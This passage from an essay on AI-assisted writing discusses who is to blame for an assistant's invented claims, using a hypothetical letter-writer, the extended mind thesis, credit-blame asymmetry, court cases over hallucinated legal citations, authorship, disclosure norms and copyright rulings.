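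Extremity and direction are also separate quantities, so the average of one can stay the same while the other changes. Suppose two posts sit at 70 and 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the assistant moves them to 80 and 20, both writers look more extreme, but the average position is still 50. If it moves them to 80 and 40, the average position rises by 10, but average extremity stays the same because one writer looks 10 points more extreme and the other 10 points more moderate. The results from Röttger's readers and Tsirtsis's programs could therefore both be correct for the same assistant.

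No study has yet applied all three measurements to the same texts. Researchers could ask each writer for her opinion, have her write a draft, and then have her and an assistant revise it separately. Readers and stance-scoring programs would judge all three versions unlabeled. If the assistant's version differed from the draft but matched the writer's own revision, the assistant would have made roughly the changes she was going to make anyway. If readers placed the assistant's version further from her stated opinion than either of her own, the assistant would have misrepresented her, even if she liked the result.

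## Who is responsible for what the assistant contributed?

Nora asks her assistant to make her paragraph about traffic more concrete. It adds a false claim that Harker Haulage, a local firm, paid a fine last year for speeding on Mill Road. Nora likes the paragraph and sends the letter. A councillor reads it out at a meeting, and the firm loses a customer.

Nora signed the letter, so she is answerable for it, meaning that Harker Haulage and others can rightly ask her to give and defend the reasons for what it says. But someone can be answerable without being to blame, as when a new head teacher has to answer for an error her predecessor made in the school's accounts. Whether Nora is to blame depends on what she could have done and known.

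### Four steps

We can assign responsibility for a false or harmful statement in four steps.

1. *Who could control it?* Nora could have deleted the sentence before anyone else saw it. The company behind the assistant couldn't control this particular sentence, but it had some control over how often its model invents facts about real firms.
2. *Who could have known it was false?* This includes anything that a reasonable check would have revealed. The more harm a claim could do, the more checking it needs, and an accusation against a named firm needs a good deal.
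3. *Who took it over as their own?* Nora did when she signed the letter. The councillor did too, unless he made it clear that he was only quoting her.
4. *Who built the tool, and did they contribute to the fault?* The company may have known about the problem and kept quiet, or advertised the assistant as more reliable than it was.

Blaming one of these people doesn't reduce the blame the others deserve. If the company was careless, Nora was no less careless herself, although a court might make them share the cost.

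The second step depends on how she used the assistant. She should expect new claims when she asks for a new paragraph, but when she asks only for better wording, she may think she has already checked the content because she wrote it. She had as much control over the change from "may damage" to "will destroy" as over the sentence about the fine, but less reason to look for it. That excuse will get weaker as more people learn that assistants make such changes.

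For the fourth step, *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers emphasise the risk of inaccurate output and put disclaimers on text that may contain errors, and that institutions train their staff to use language models responsibly. A general disclaimer may not help much, since warnings about bias made no difference in the co-writing experiments. A company that knows its users ignore the notice can't meet its duty just by displaying it. The assistant would help Nora more by marking the sentence about the fine as one it had no source for.

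### If the assistant is part of her mind

The extended mind thesis seems to offer a shortcut past these steps:

1. The assistant is part of Nora's mind.
2. So the mistake about the fine arose in her mind.
3. A mistake that arises in a person's mind is her own mistake.
4. People are to blame for their own mistakes.
5. So Nora is to blame for the mistake about the fine.

This argument has some merit. If Twin Otto sends a tourist to 51st Street, he can't excuse himself by saying that he knew the way and only his notebook was wrong. Likewise, Nora can't claim the assistant's good ideas as her own thinking while treating its bad ones as somebody else's.

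But "her own mistake" means a mistake that belongs to her mind in step 3, and a mistake that is her fault in step 4. People often misremember things through no fault of their own. A witness who saw a robber for two seconds in the dark may sincerely pick out the wrong man. But a nurse who gives the wrong dose from memory, with the patient's chart on the wall beside her, is to blame, because she could easily have checked and knew what was at stake. Both memories failed, so the difference in blame must lie in what each person could have known and done about it.

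An assistant also has a maker, whereas no company maintains Inga's memory. If a drug damaged her memory and the manufacturer had hidden the risk, we would blame the manufacturer for many of her later mistakes, even though they arose in her own head. A provider whose faulty update makes an assistant invent fines is in a similar position. It would still bear some responsibility even if the assistant counted as part of Nora's mind.

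Premise 1 is also doubtful where people most want to use the argument. The sentence about the fine was new to Nora, so it fails the condition of past endorsement and wasn't a belief she already had. She would still be to blame if the assistant were wholly outside her mind, just as a minister who reads out a speech without checking it is responsible for its errors even if an adviser wrote it. The extended mind thesis mainly affects which excuse Nora would give. She might say "I misremembered" if the assistant is part of her mind and "I had bad advice" if it isn't, but neither excuse works unless she took reasonable care.

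Chalmers gives Clark, who started "The Extended Mind", primary responsibility for the paper. Clark wrote the first draft alone, and Chalmers covered it with handwritten comments. Chalmers then revised it, and Clark commented on the new version. So even a leading defender of the extended mind thesis doesn't think that sharing the thinking means sharing the responsibility equally.

Chalmers was giving a friend credit for a successful article, however, and blame may work differently. Starting a piece of work is a good reason to hold someone responsible for the whole, but not to blame her for every sentence. If a co-author adds an invented reference to the third draft, the person who had the original idea isn't at fault unless she should have caught it. Nora began the letter, so she bears primary responsibility for it in Chalmers's sense, but we still need the second step to decide how far she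 is to blame for the fine.

### Is tampering with the assistant an injury to the user?

If an assistant can be part of a person, damaging it might be an injury to her. An intruder who gets into Nora's account and rewrites her note to say that she supports the northern route might then be injuring Nora. Chalmers similarly writes, in a passage quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*, that if the thesis is right, stealing his smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft.

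Carter and Palermos (2016), in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, turn the idea into an argument:

1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental and other faculties is personal assault.
2. Outside devices can partly make up a person's mental faculties, if she has integrated them in the right way.
3. So intentionally compromising such a device is plausibly personal assault.

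Carter and Palermos support premise 1 with a UK legal precedent under which bodily injury includes injury to the parts of the body "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They take this to define injury by what a part does, regardless of what it is made of. But the precedent refers to parts of the *body*. They expect the reply that whoever wrote such definitions never imagined that a person could include anything beyond the body, and they answer that new technology may now force the law to consider it.

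For premise 2, Carter and Palermos require continuous two-way feedback between person and device. Phone numbers stored on a SIM card fail this test because looking one up is one-way, whereas everyday use of a laptop or smartphone passes. In Nora's case, this test nearly reverses the results of the four conditions. Her stored note, the best candidate for a belief, would probably fail, while the rapid exchange of suggestions as she types would pass. So sabotaging her sentence completion could be an assault, but secretly reversing her recorded opinion could not, even though that seems worse.

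An episode of the podcast on John Danaher's blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), discusses three doubts about extended assault, concerning pain, disability and replacement. The lack of pain doesn't seem decisive, since a drug that painlessly erased someone's memories would still injure her. The other two matter more. If Nora can restore her notes from a backup in ten minutes, losing them is only a nuisance. But Otto may be unable to find his way around without his notebook, and a new one wouldn't contain his entries. The harm depends on what the person can no longer do and for how long, which we can establish without deciding whether the notes are part of her mind.

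In *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, Ruiz Rivera (2026) argues against Carter and Palermos that "extended assault" is either just a new name that follows from accepting extended cognition, or rests on the mistaken idea that the moral right against assault gives stronger protection than the right against property damage. Burning down a family's home is property damage, for example, but it is far worse than shoving someone in a queue, which is assault. Ruiz Rivera also argues that the extended mind thesis can't reliably ground legal protections. The reply is convincing about the seriousness of the harm, but a defender could still say that the *kind* of wrong matters, as it does when someone reads a diary without damaging it.

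Palermos's later book, *Cyborg Rights* (2025), argues that accepting extended minds means rethinking mental privacy, mental integrity and personal integrity. Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights*, worries that this could lead to an "undue assimilation" of things that ought to stay distinct. Nora's case gives some reason to keep them distinct. If the intruder had deleted her note, she would know that something was missing. Since he changed it, she may sign a letter supporting the route she opposes. That is manipulation, which Clowes, in *The ethics of the extended mind*, treats as a separate ethical concern from mental privacy. Because he manipulated her, the intruder bears most of the blame for the letter, unless the note looked so odd that Nora should have stopped to think.

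When a company withdraws an assistant for ordinary business reasons, that isn't assault as Carter and Palermos define it, because their definition requires intentional harm. But users may still have a complaint about how the company does it. A landlord may end a tenancy, but he may not change the locks overnight with the tenant's belongings inside. Similarly, a company that has encouraged people to store years of notes in its assistant owes them notice and a copy of the notes. The duty is stronger towards someone like Otto, who can't manage without his notes, even if they were never part of his mind.

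### Why credit is harder to earn than blame

Suppose the same letter, with its false sentence about Harker Haulage, also persuades the council to reject the northern route. If Nora did little more than press a few keys, we might blame her for the false sentence but hesitate to praise her for persuading the council.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that it's fair for a person who uses an assistant to get less credit for good results but just as much blame for bad ones. A person can deserve blame for a bad result she didn't intend if she was reckless or negligent. To deserve credit for a good result, she has to put in effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice. An assistant makes credit harder to earn because it reduces the effort and talent that a text requires. She still owes other people the same care, so the standard for blame doesn't change.

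The asymmetry is older than AI. Someone who leaves a gate open is to blame when the cattle get out, but someone who buys a winning lottery ticket hasn't achieved anything. Assistants make the asymmetry matter more because they let people produce good text with very little effort. It should also be largest for careless users. If Nora had checked whether Harker Haulage had really paid a fine, she would have avoided blame and earned some credit for the work of checking.

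Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, describe what happens when good results of this kind pile up. An achievement gap arises when work produces something valuable but the people involved can't claim it as their achievement. It is the counterpart of the better-known responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody is clearly to blame. Danaher and Nyholm judge an achievement by four things:

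- how valuable the result is
- how much the person contributed to it, other than by luck
- what it cost her in effort, time or other commitment
- how voluntarily she did it

Nora's letter was valuable to her side and voluntary, but if the assistant found the arguments and the words, she contributed little to it and put little effort into it. How much of the achievement is hers depends largely on how she divided the work. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish workers who make the plans that a machine carries out from workers who carry out a machine's plans. Most of the achievement is Nora's if she chose the arguments and the assistant polished them, but not if the assistant chose the arguments and she corrected the street names.

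Even making the plan may not be enough. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, played moves that surprised its programmers. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that the programmers weren't responsible in any meaningful sense for its specific winning moves, although they built the program. Nora has an even weaker claim to a brilliant argument that surprised her when it appeared on the screen, since she didn't build the assistant.

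Effort is only a rough guide, though. Danaher and Nyholm accept that an opera by Mozart might be just as much an achievement even though it came easily to him, and that finding an easier way to do something can be an achievement too. So Nora might deserve credit for rejecting nine bad arguments and recognising that the tenth would move the council. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, finds the thesis ambiguous between a weak version and a strong one. The weak version holds only that automation may cause achievement gaps. A gap in one task doesn't mean that people achieve less overall. For example, Nora may have used the afternoon she saved to count lorries on Mill Road.

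### Do people judge this way?

Several of the same researchers tested whether the public shares this view in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which analysed answers from 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each person read one short story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin had either written the post unaided from information on the internet, generated it with an ordinary language model, or generated it with a personalised model trained further on Robin's past writing. The post contained either useful information that helped many people or disinformation that harmed many people. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

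The table gives the differences in average ratings. "Unclear" marks those that could easily be due to chance. A programming error spoiled the no-AI results from Singapore.

| Country | Credit: ordinary model against no AI | Credit: personalised against ordinary model | Blame: ordinary model against no AI | Blame: personalised against ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +14.3 | +11.4 | +1.8 (unclear) |
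| United States | −24.7 | +17.6 | +5.5 (unclear) | −2.7 (unclear) |
| China | −11.8 | +5.1 (unclear) | −3.1 (unclear) | +5.3 |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6 | no data | +3.7 (unclear) |

When Robin used an ordinary model, people gave Robin less credit in all three countries with usable data. They didn't reliably give less blame in any of them, and in Britain they gave more. This is good evidence for the asymmetry. Earp and colleagues also found that people gave more blame than credit in every condition, but they warn against relying on that comparison because the ratings used different scales. The extra blame for the personalised model in China was a borderline result, and it was no longer reliable once the researchers allowed for differences such as experience with language models.

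Personalisation restored much of the lost credit. Some participants explained that the model was drawing on Robin's own earlier work. This resembles the idea behind past endorsement, that what someone did earlier can make a later output more truly hers. But the participants were judging credit, not whether the model was part of Robin's mind.

Robin only skimmed the post in every version of the experiment, so the results can't show how people would judge a user who checked carefully and still missed an error. The researchers collected the answers between July and September 2023, when far fewer people used assistants, and opinions about the effort involved may have changed since. One American participant gave a reason for blame that doesn't depend on the technology: "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

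### How courts treat invented citations

Courts treat lawyers in much the same way. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of such cases had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The numbers seem to be falling. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that rate, the fourth quarter would end at about 200, though he may find more cases later. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the fall, and doesn't think the total is large, all things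 considered. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database generally covers only cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses any that nobody noticed.

A Delaware ruling from November 2026 separates answerability from blame. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach of the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local counsel, had the least chance to check the brief. He said that he had received it at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors anyway.

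*CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a High Court ruling made in London on 29 October 2026. A prosecutor had relied on a nonexistent judgment, *R v J*, when she decided to continue prosecuting a boy over something he allegedly did at the age of 11. Her written record mentioned the judgment three times, and a more senior prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the problem. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error hadn't changed the outcome. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer produced during an internet search, so she may never have decided to use an assistant. She could still have looked the case up, and so could the colleague who confirmed her decision. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports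 that the prosecution service had cited a fictitious case to the High Court before.

Penalties can be much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already ended the case as a sanction, and noted that the lawyer had given the others the "runaround" when they tried to collect the money. In another case, ChatGPT made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

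The judges in these rulings were enforcing duties that lawyers and litigants owe to the court. A software company owes the court no such duty, so the rulings leave open its share of the responsibility, the fourth step. Buying a specialised product doesn't excuse a lawyer from checking its output. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools included false material in 17% to 33% of their answers, even though they look up real documents before answering. Those tools are older than the current ones. The same page describes a new court rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

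Hicks notes that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, often because they can't get a lawyer. They have less training than a prosecutor, so on the second step we should expect less of them. But the Free Law Project, which Hicks writes for, offers free tools for checking AI's work against real court records. As checking gets easier, "I couldn't have known" becomes a weaker excuse for people without lawyers too.

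## Who is the author of a co-written text?

Nora signed her letter to the council, so she has to answer for all of it, including the false claim about Harker Haulage. That doesn't settle whether she wrote it. If a councillor asks, "Did you write this yourself?", he could mean any of four things:

- *Origin.* Did she think of the claims and reasons?
- *Form.* Did she choose the words, their order and what to emphasise?
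- *Answerability.* Can people rightly ask her to defend the letter?
- *Sense of ownership.* Does she feel that the letter is hers?

When someone writes a letter alone, the answer to all four questions is normally yes, so the single word "author" covers them. The answers could differ long before AI. A translator, for example, chooses the words of a novel whose story came from someone else. The feeling of ownership can also be mistaken, as when a man believes he made up a joke that his brother told him.

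A person can originate an idea that others have already had. Many people have thought of charging lorries to use a road, but Nora would still have originated the proposal in her letter if she had arrived at it from what she knew about the town.

With an assistant, the answers can change from one sentence to the next.

| Part of the letter | Origin | Form | Answerability | Sense of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
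| Her stored objection to the northern route | Nora | Nora, if the assistant returned her own words | Nora | Very likely |
| "May damage", changed to "will destroy" | Nora for the damage, the assistant for the certainty | Mostly Nora, but the assistant chose the words that matter | Nora | Likely, because the rest is familiar |
| "Difficult for older residents to cross" | Nora, if she already thought so; otherwise the assistant | Shared: she began the sentence and accepted its ending | Nora | Likely, because it is a few words in her own sentence |
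| The paragraph on lorry tolls | The assistant, though Nora chose the topic | The assistant | Nora | Doubtful |

Nora's claim to the origin and form of the text is weakest in the toll paragraph. She is most likely to overlook the change to "will destroy", because a sentence can still feel like hers after its meaning has changed.

### If the assistant is part of the writer

The extended mind thesis threatens to make most of that table pointless. If the assistant is part of Nora, then whatever the table credits to the assistant belongs to Nora as well:

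1. The assistant is part of Nora's mind.
2. If a text comes from a person's mind, that person wrote it.
3. So Nora, extended by her assistant, wrote every word of the letter.
4. A writer's authorship erodes only if somebody or something else wrote part of her text.
5. So Nora's authorship has not eroded.

By this argument, she could have the assistant write the whole letter and still be the letter's sole author. We can accept that conclusion, reject premise 1, or reject premise 2 on the grounds that being part of a mind is different from being a source of authorship.

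Three older cases help us choose between accounts of authorship. Most people would say that a ghostwriter wrote the speech he was hired to write, that using a thesaurus doesn't make a writer any less the author of her text, and that an idea that comes to someone in the bath without her trying is her own. A good account should agree with these judgments or explain why they are wrong.

#### Accepting the conclusion

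A writer who uses a thesaurus or gets an idea in the bath is still the author, but a ghostwriter makes authorship harder to settle. Clark and Chalmers allowed that one person could be part of another's mind. Suppose a minister has had the same speechwriter for twenty years and reads out whatever he gives her. If he is part of her mind, it follows, implausibly, that she wrote all her speeches herself.

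A defender could reply that the speechwriter's new sentences aren't part of the minister's mind, because she has never endorsed them. But Nora had never endorsed the toll paragraph either. To preserve the ghostwriter's authorship this way, the defender has to give up premise 1 for the passages in dispute.

Accepting the conclusion also leaves the original worry unresolved. Even if the extended Nora wrote the toll paragraph, the Nora who speaks at a council meeting with her phone switched off contributed only a request for it. And if forty neighbours use the same assistant, the council receives letters from forty extended writers who all have that assistant as a part. The council would still want to know how much of each letter came from the neighbour.

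#### Rejecting the extension

Anyone who thinks the mind ends at perception and action will reject premise 1. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives a narrower reason to reject it, that people who use a language model well check its output and so only consult it. On either view, the assistant is like the ghostwriter, and Nora didn't write the text it produced.

The narrower reason can assign credit the wrong way round. The argument could still make Nora the author of the whole letter if she accepts everything unchecked, but she would have to share the credit if she is careful.

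The thesaurus is a problem for both versions. It supplied a word from outside the writer's mind, yet nobody thinks it wrote part of her letter. So an outside source doesn't always reduce the writer's authorship, and a critic of the extended mind still has to explain why some sources do.

A critic can say that an idea that comes unbidden belongs to the person who had it, because it arose inside their head. That is usually right, but an idea can come from a person's own memory and still be someone else's work. In 1976 an American judge found that George Harrison had unconsciously copied the tune of "My Sweet Lord" from "He's So Fine", a song by the Chiffons.

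#### Separating the mind from authorship

Harrison's case is a counterexample to premise 2. So is a poem that Inga knows by heart. She can produce it whenever she likes, from a memory that everyone agrees is part of her mind, but she didn't write it.

A defender could restrict the premise to texts that a mind composes rather than repeats, and the assistant does compose. But we would then have to ask whose choices went into the composing, a question the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

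A better guide to origin is how far the content depends on the writer's history and judgement. If Nora had lived a different life and typed the same request, the toll paragraph would have been much the same. But if she thinks, while washing up, that the school bus could use the bypass, that idea comes from her years of waiting at the stop on Mill Road. She wouldn't have had it if she had lived a different life. A thesaurus offers everyone the same list, but the word she picks depends on what she wants to say. The ghostwriter's speech depends mainly on what he has read and how he thinks.

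A text can depend on a person's history without that person being its author. A biography depends on its subject's life throughout, but the subject didn't write it. Likewise, an assistant that has read all of Nora's notes could produce a letter about her concerns, full of her favourite phrases, without her choosing anything in it. To be the letter's author, she also has to exercise some judgement over its claims.

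This third response gives the expected answer in all three cases, and it doesn't require deciding whether the extended mind thesis is true. A believer in the thesis and a critic could agree that Nora didn't originate the argument for a toll. They would disagree only about whether the argument was made inside her mind.

### Are conclusions reached with an AI adviser authentic?

Philosophers have similarly debated whether a moral conclusion that someone reaches with an AI adviser's help is really her own. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) discuss the objection that such advice gives her only an imitation of moral reasoning. On this view, the adviser hands her the result "on a plate", so she never works anything out, and her ability to do so may weaken.

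Erler and Müller reply that people needn't do all their own reasoning. In one example, Theodore wants a decent pension but doesn't want to learn about investing, so he leaves the decisions to a trusted adviser, human or artificial. Nobody should criticise him for that. But they think moral questions are different. Someone who always deferred to a moral adviser on serious choices, and could defend them only by repeating what it had told him, would have failed to develop an important part of himself.

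One reply draws on the extended mind thesis. Suppose that Theodore also has a moral adviser on his phone that is always available, and that he always accepts its advice without hesitation. If the adviser is part of his mind, then its moral reasoning is authentically his. Erler and Müller consider this reply weak because it depends on a controversial thesis.

It has another weakness. The adviser becomes part of Theodore's mind only if he accepts everything it tells him without hesitation, which is the habit that caused the worry. Even if the reasoning did take place in his mind, that wouldn't make it authentic. A man's fear of spiders is in his mind, but he may still regard it as something that happens to him rather than an expression of who he is.

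Erler and Müller put more hope in how people design and use advisers. Giubilini and Savulescu propose an adviser that works out what follows from the user's stated values. Lara and Deckers prefer a "Socratic" adviser, which asks questions until the user reaches a sounder view herself. A user can also overrule an ordinary adviser, or follow it only after thinking through its reasons. Erler and Müller conclude that the same considerations about autonomy apply to AI advisers as to human ones.

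It is easier to make an idea authentically one's own in this sense after the fact than to become its origin. People get many of their convictions from parents, friends and books, and make them their own by understanding them and living by them. If Nora thinks about the toll for a week, argues with her brother about it and decides that it is fair, the conclusion is authentically hers, though the assistant still wrote the paragraph.

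### The approval test

Röttger and colleagues found that writers often approve AI text very readily. Approval must matter somewhat, since a writer who reads a text and agrees with it is in a different position from one who never read it. But if Nora would have approved a paragraph *against* the toll just as readily, her approval is no evidence of what she thinks.

A writer can test this herself:

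1. Before reading the draft, ask the assistant for a second one that takes the opposite position, with the same length, tone and polish.
2. Read both, and ask of each whether she would have signed it if it had been the only one.
3. If she would have refused one of them, say why, in terms of the subject and not the style.

If she refuses one and can give a reason, her approval of the other reflects her own judgement, so she can claim its position as hers, though she has no better claim to the wording than before. If she would have signed either, signing makes her answerable for the text but doesn't make its position hers. If she rejects one only because it sounds stiff, she has a view about the prose but not yet about the toll.

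The test is less reliable if she has already read the draft, because the draft will seem familiar and the opposite version will seem like an objection to it. She can reduce this problem by waiting a day and asking for the opposite version in a new conversation.

The test applies to claims and reasons, not to wording, so a writer who would have accepted "hard" as readily as "difficult" is no less the author. It also applies only where the writer did nothing but approve the text. A barrister who wrote her own speech is still its author, even though she might have argued for the other side if the other client had called first.

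Someone might object that the test is unfair to open-minded people. Nora knows little about tolls, so she might reasonably find a good case for either side convincing. But then her position depends on which paragraph the assistant happened to write. She could honestly tell the council that she had read a good argument for a toll, which is different from telling it that she wants one. The test may also help her form a view, because she has to weigh both sides when she compares the two paragraphs.

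The co-writing experiments resemble this test carried out on groups. The groups in the study by Jakesch and colleagues leaned towards the side their assistant favoured, so the position some writers took in their texts must have depended on which assistant they had.

### Does the text feel like one's own?

A writer's sense of ownership matters to her, and some theories rely on it. Midtended cognition, for example, requires her to keep some sense of agency or authorship. Researchers have measured the sense of ownership in several ways.

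#### The AI ghostwriter effect

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments run with GPT-3 in 2022, when few people had habits or rules for crediting such a system. In the first, 30 people each posted four postcards on a website, as if from a trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of one the AI had generated, chose one from three the AI had generated, and posted one AI-generated postcard unchanged.

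Participants felt that the three AI-generated cards belonged much less to them than the card they had written. Yet when they filled in the author's name, most put their own, and only six or seven of the 30 mentioned the AI on any given card. Draxler and colleagues call it the AI ghostwriter effect when people don't consider themselves the owners of an AI's text but don't publicly credit the AI either.

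In the second experiment, 96 people received two postcards, one supposedly by an AI and the other by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. GPT-3 had in fact generated both. Participants picked the authors from a list, and 71 credited the AI while 79 credited Sasha. About three quarters therefore named the AI, compared with fewer than a quarter in the first experiment, where people filled in a blank field. The experiments differed in other ways too, but it seems likely that many people in the first one left the AI out because they hadn't thought of it as something to name, not because they were hiding it.

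Draxler and colleagues also conclude that people credit an AI less than a human. But the difference was only eight people, which is weak evidence, and they report a larger test statistic than those counts could produce. People's sense of ownership correlated only weakly (0.24) with whether they credited the AI, so a byline doesn't reliably show whether the person named in it feels like the author.

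#### Newer studies

In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI writing coach. They had to ask for each suggestion, and none was longer than a sentence. On a seven-point scale, they rated their sense of ownership about 1.0 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. They also rated the assisted tasks as less work, by about 0.9 points.

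Each kind of help went with a different kind of text, so some of the drop may have nothing to do with AI. People may feel less attached to a business proposal than to an email. Another result doesn't have this problem. Zhang and colleagues gave half the participants suggestions based on a sample of their own writing. These participants' sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher, even though they took about five percentage points more of their text from the assistant.

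Draxler and colleagues had found no such benefit from personalised text. But their groups had only about 15 people each, and participants could make few or no changes, so the two results don't seriously conflict.

The order of work also seems to matter. In *PeerPen* (2026), people used an AI system to write supportive messages for an online mental health community. Several who edited the AI's text described themselves as proofreaders. One said it would have been better to write the message first and have the AI refine it, and another participant who worked that way found it effective. The researchers suggest that who goes first may matter more than who contributes most. This rests on a few people's comments, but it agrees with research cited in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), in which people felt less ownership when the AI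 acted as writer than as editor.

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one task they had done with AI that felt like their own and one that didn't. Work didn't feel like their own when they had only approved the AI's suggestions. "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one wrote. People felt ownership when they had led the work, gone back and forth with the AI or rewritten its text. Some felt it most strongly after rejecting a bad draft, because seeing what they didn't want helped them work out what they did want.

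People didn't need the skill to do a task themselves to feel that the result was theirs. Only 42% said they could definitely have done the task they owned without AI, compared with 63% for the task they disowned. Two respondents had wanted for years to make illustrated books but couldn't draw, and felt that the AI's pictures realised their own vision. The disowned tasks were more often chores, such as routine emails, that people could easily have done and didn't care about. Not understanding the result also weakened people's sense of ownership. One respondent, who didn't understand much of the code the AI had produced, didn't feel responsible for it.

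Only 52 people completed the survey, and most were well educated and used AI heavily. The survey can show what affects some people's sense of ownership, but not how common each influence is.

### Telling the reader

Whether people feel a text is their own is separate from whether they disclose the AI's help. Wei and colleagues found that some people were proud of their work but didn't mention the AI because of the stigma, while others readily mentioned it because they didn't want credit they hadn't earned. Many disliked a plain "made with AI" label and preferred to explain what the AI had done, so that readers wouldn't assume it had done everything.

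Readers and writers also disagree about when disclosure is necessary. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people to judge imaginary situations as either the reader or the writer. Those judging as readers were more likely to think the writer should disclose the use of AI. Both groups were more likely to want disclosure when the AI had contributed something the writer couldn't have produced, or when much of its text went straight into the final version. The writer's effort had no significant effect, and the text's purpose (to inform, to entertain or to help someone assess the writer) made no difference overall.

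Fang and colleagues were surprised to find that when the writer had let the AI take the lead, readers thought disclosure more necessary but writers thought it less necessary. Perhaps a writer who has barely guided the text doesn't feel that she is presenting it as her own, so she sees nothing to disclose, while the reader sees her name on it. If real writers behave like these participants, they will be least likely to disclose AI use when readers most want to know about it.

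So if Nora relied on her own sense of what to mention, she might tell the council that an assistant had polished her objection to the route, which she feels confident about, and say nothing about the toll paragraph. The council would find it more useful to hear about the toll paragraph than about the polishing.

### What journals require

Academic publishers define authorship mainly by accountability. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires an author to have made a substantial contribution to the work, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and accepted accountability for the work. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* says that journals should not list a chatbot as an author, because a chatbot can't be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The human authors are responsible for whatever the chatbot contributed.

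The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) gives much the same reason. A chatbot can't approve the final version or be accountable for it, and in most countries an author must be a legal person. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, took the same position in 2023. It added that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

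None of these reasons depends on how good the AI's work is. A model could think of the hypothesis, analyse the data and write every sentence, and it still wouldn't be an author. But the person who only approved the result wouldn't qualify either, because an author must meet all four of ICMJE's requirements and she would have met only the last two. The paper would then have no author, even though someone was accountable for it. Under the journals' rule, as under the approval test, a signature alone isn't enough.

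Journals handle the AI's contribution through disclosure. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance in January, and under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors, reviewers and editors should all state which tool they used and for what purpose. Failing to disclose can count as misconduct in some circumstances. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* is more specific and requires a published statement of which elements the AI generated. Such a statement is closer than a simple label to what the people surveyed by Wei and colleagues wanted, and it would let a reader distinguish Nora's objection to the route from the toll paragraph.

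### What copyright protects

American copyright law protects expression, such as the particular words of a paragraph, but leaves the ideas free for anyone to use. The author therefore has to be whoever determined the expression.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that existing law can handle AI without new legislation. Using AI to assist human creativity doesn't affect copyright protection, but using it to replace that creativity does. A person's own expression remains protected even if the work also contains AI-generated material. Prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result to count as its author, at least with the technology then generally available. The Office decides each case on its facts.

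If Nora's letter came under these rules, copyright would cover the sentences she wrote, even if she asked an assistant to tidy them. It probably wouldn't cover the toll paragraph, because she only asked for it to be written. A neighbour could then copy that paragraph into his own letter without her permission. She would still be responsible for the paragraph in her letter, even if the law didn't count her as its author.

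#### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler built a system called the Creativity Machine and tried to register a picture it had made, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", with the machine as its author. The Copyright Office refused. In 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

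The Supreme Court's refusal leaves the appeals court's ruling in place but doesn't decide the question. According to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026), the Court could still consider the human authorship requirement in a later case. The *Thaler* case is also little help on co-writing. Thaler presented the picture as the machine's own work, so the judges didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute.

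#### Do hundreds of prompts amount to control?

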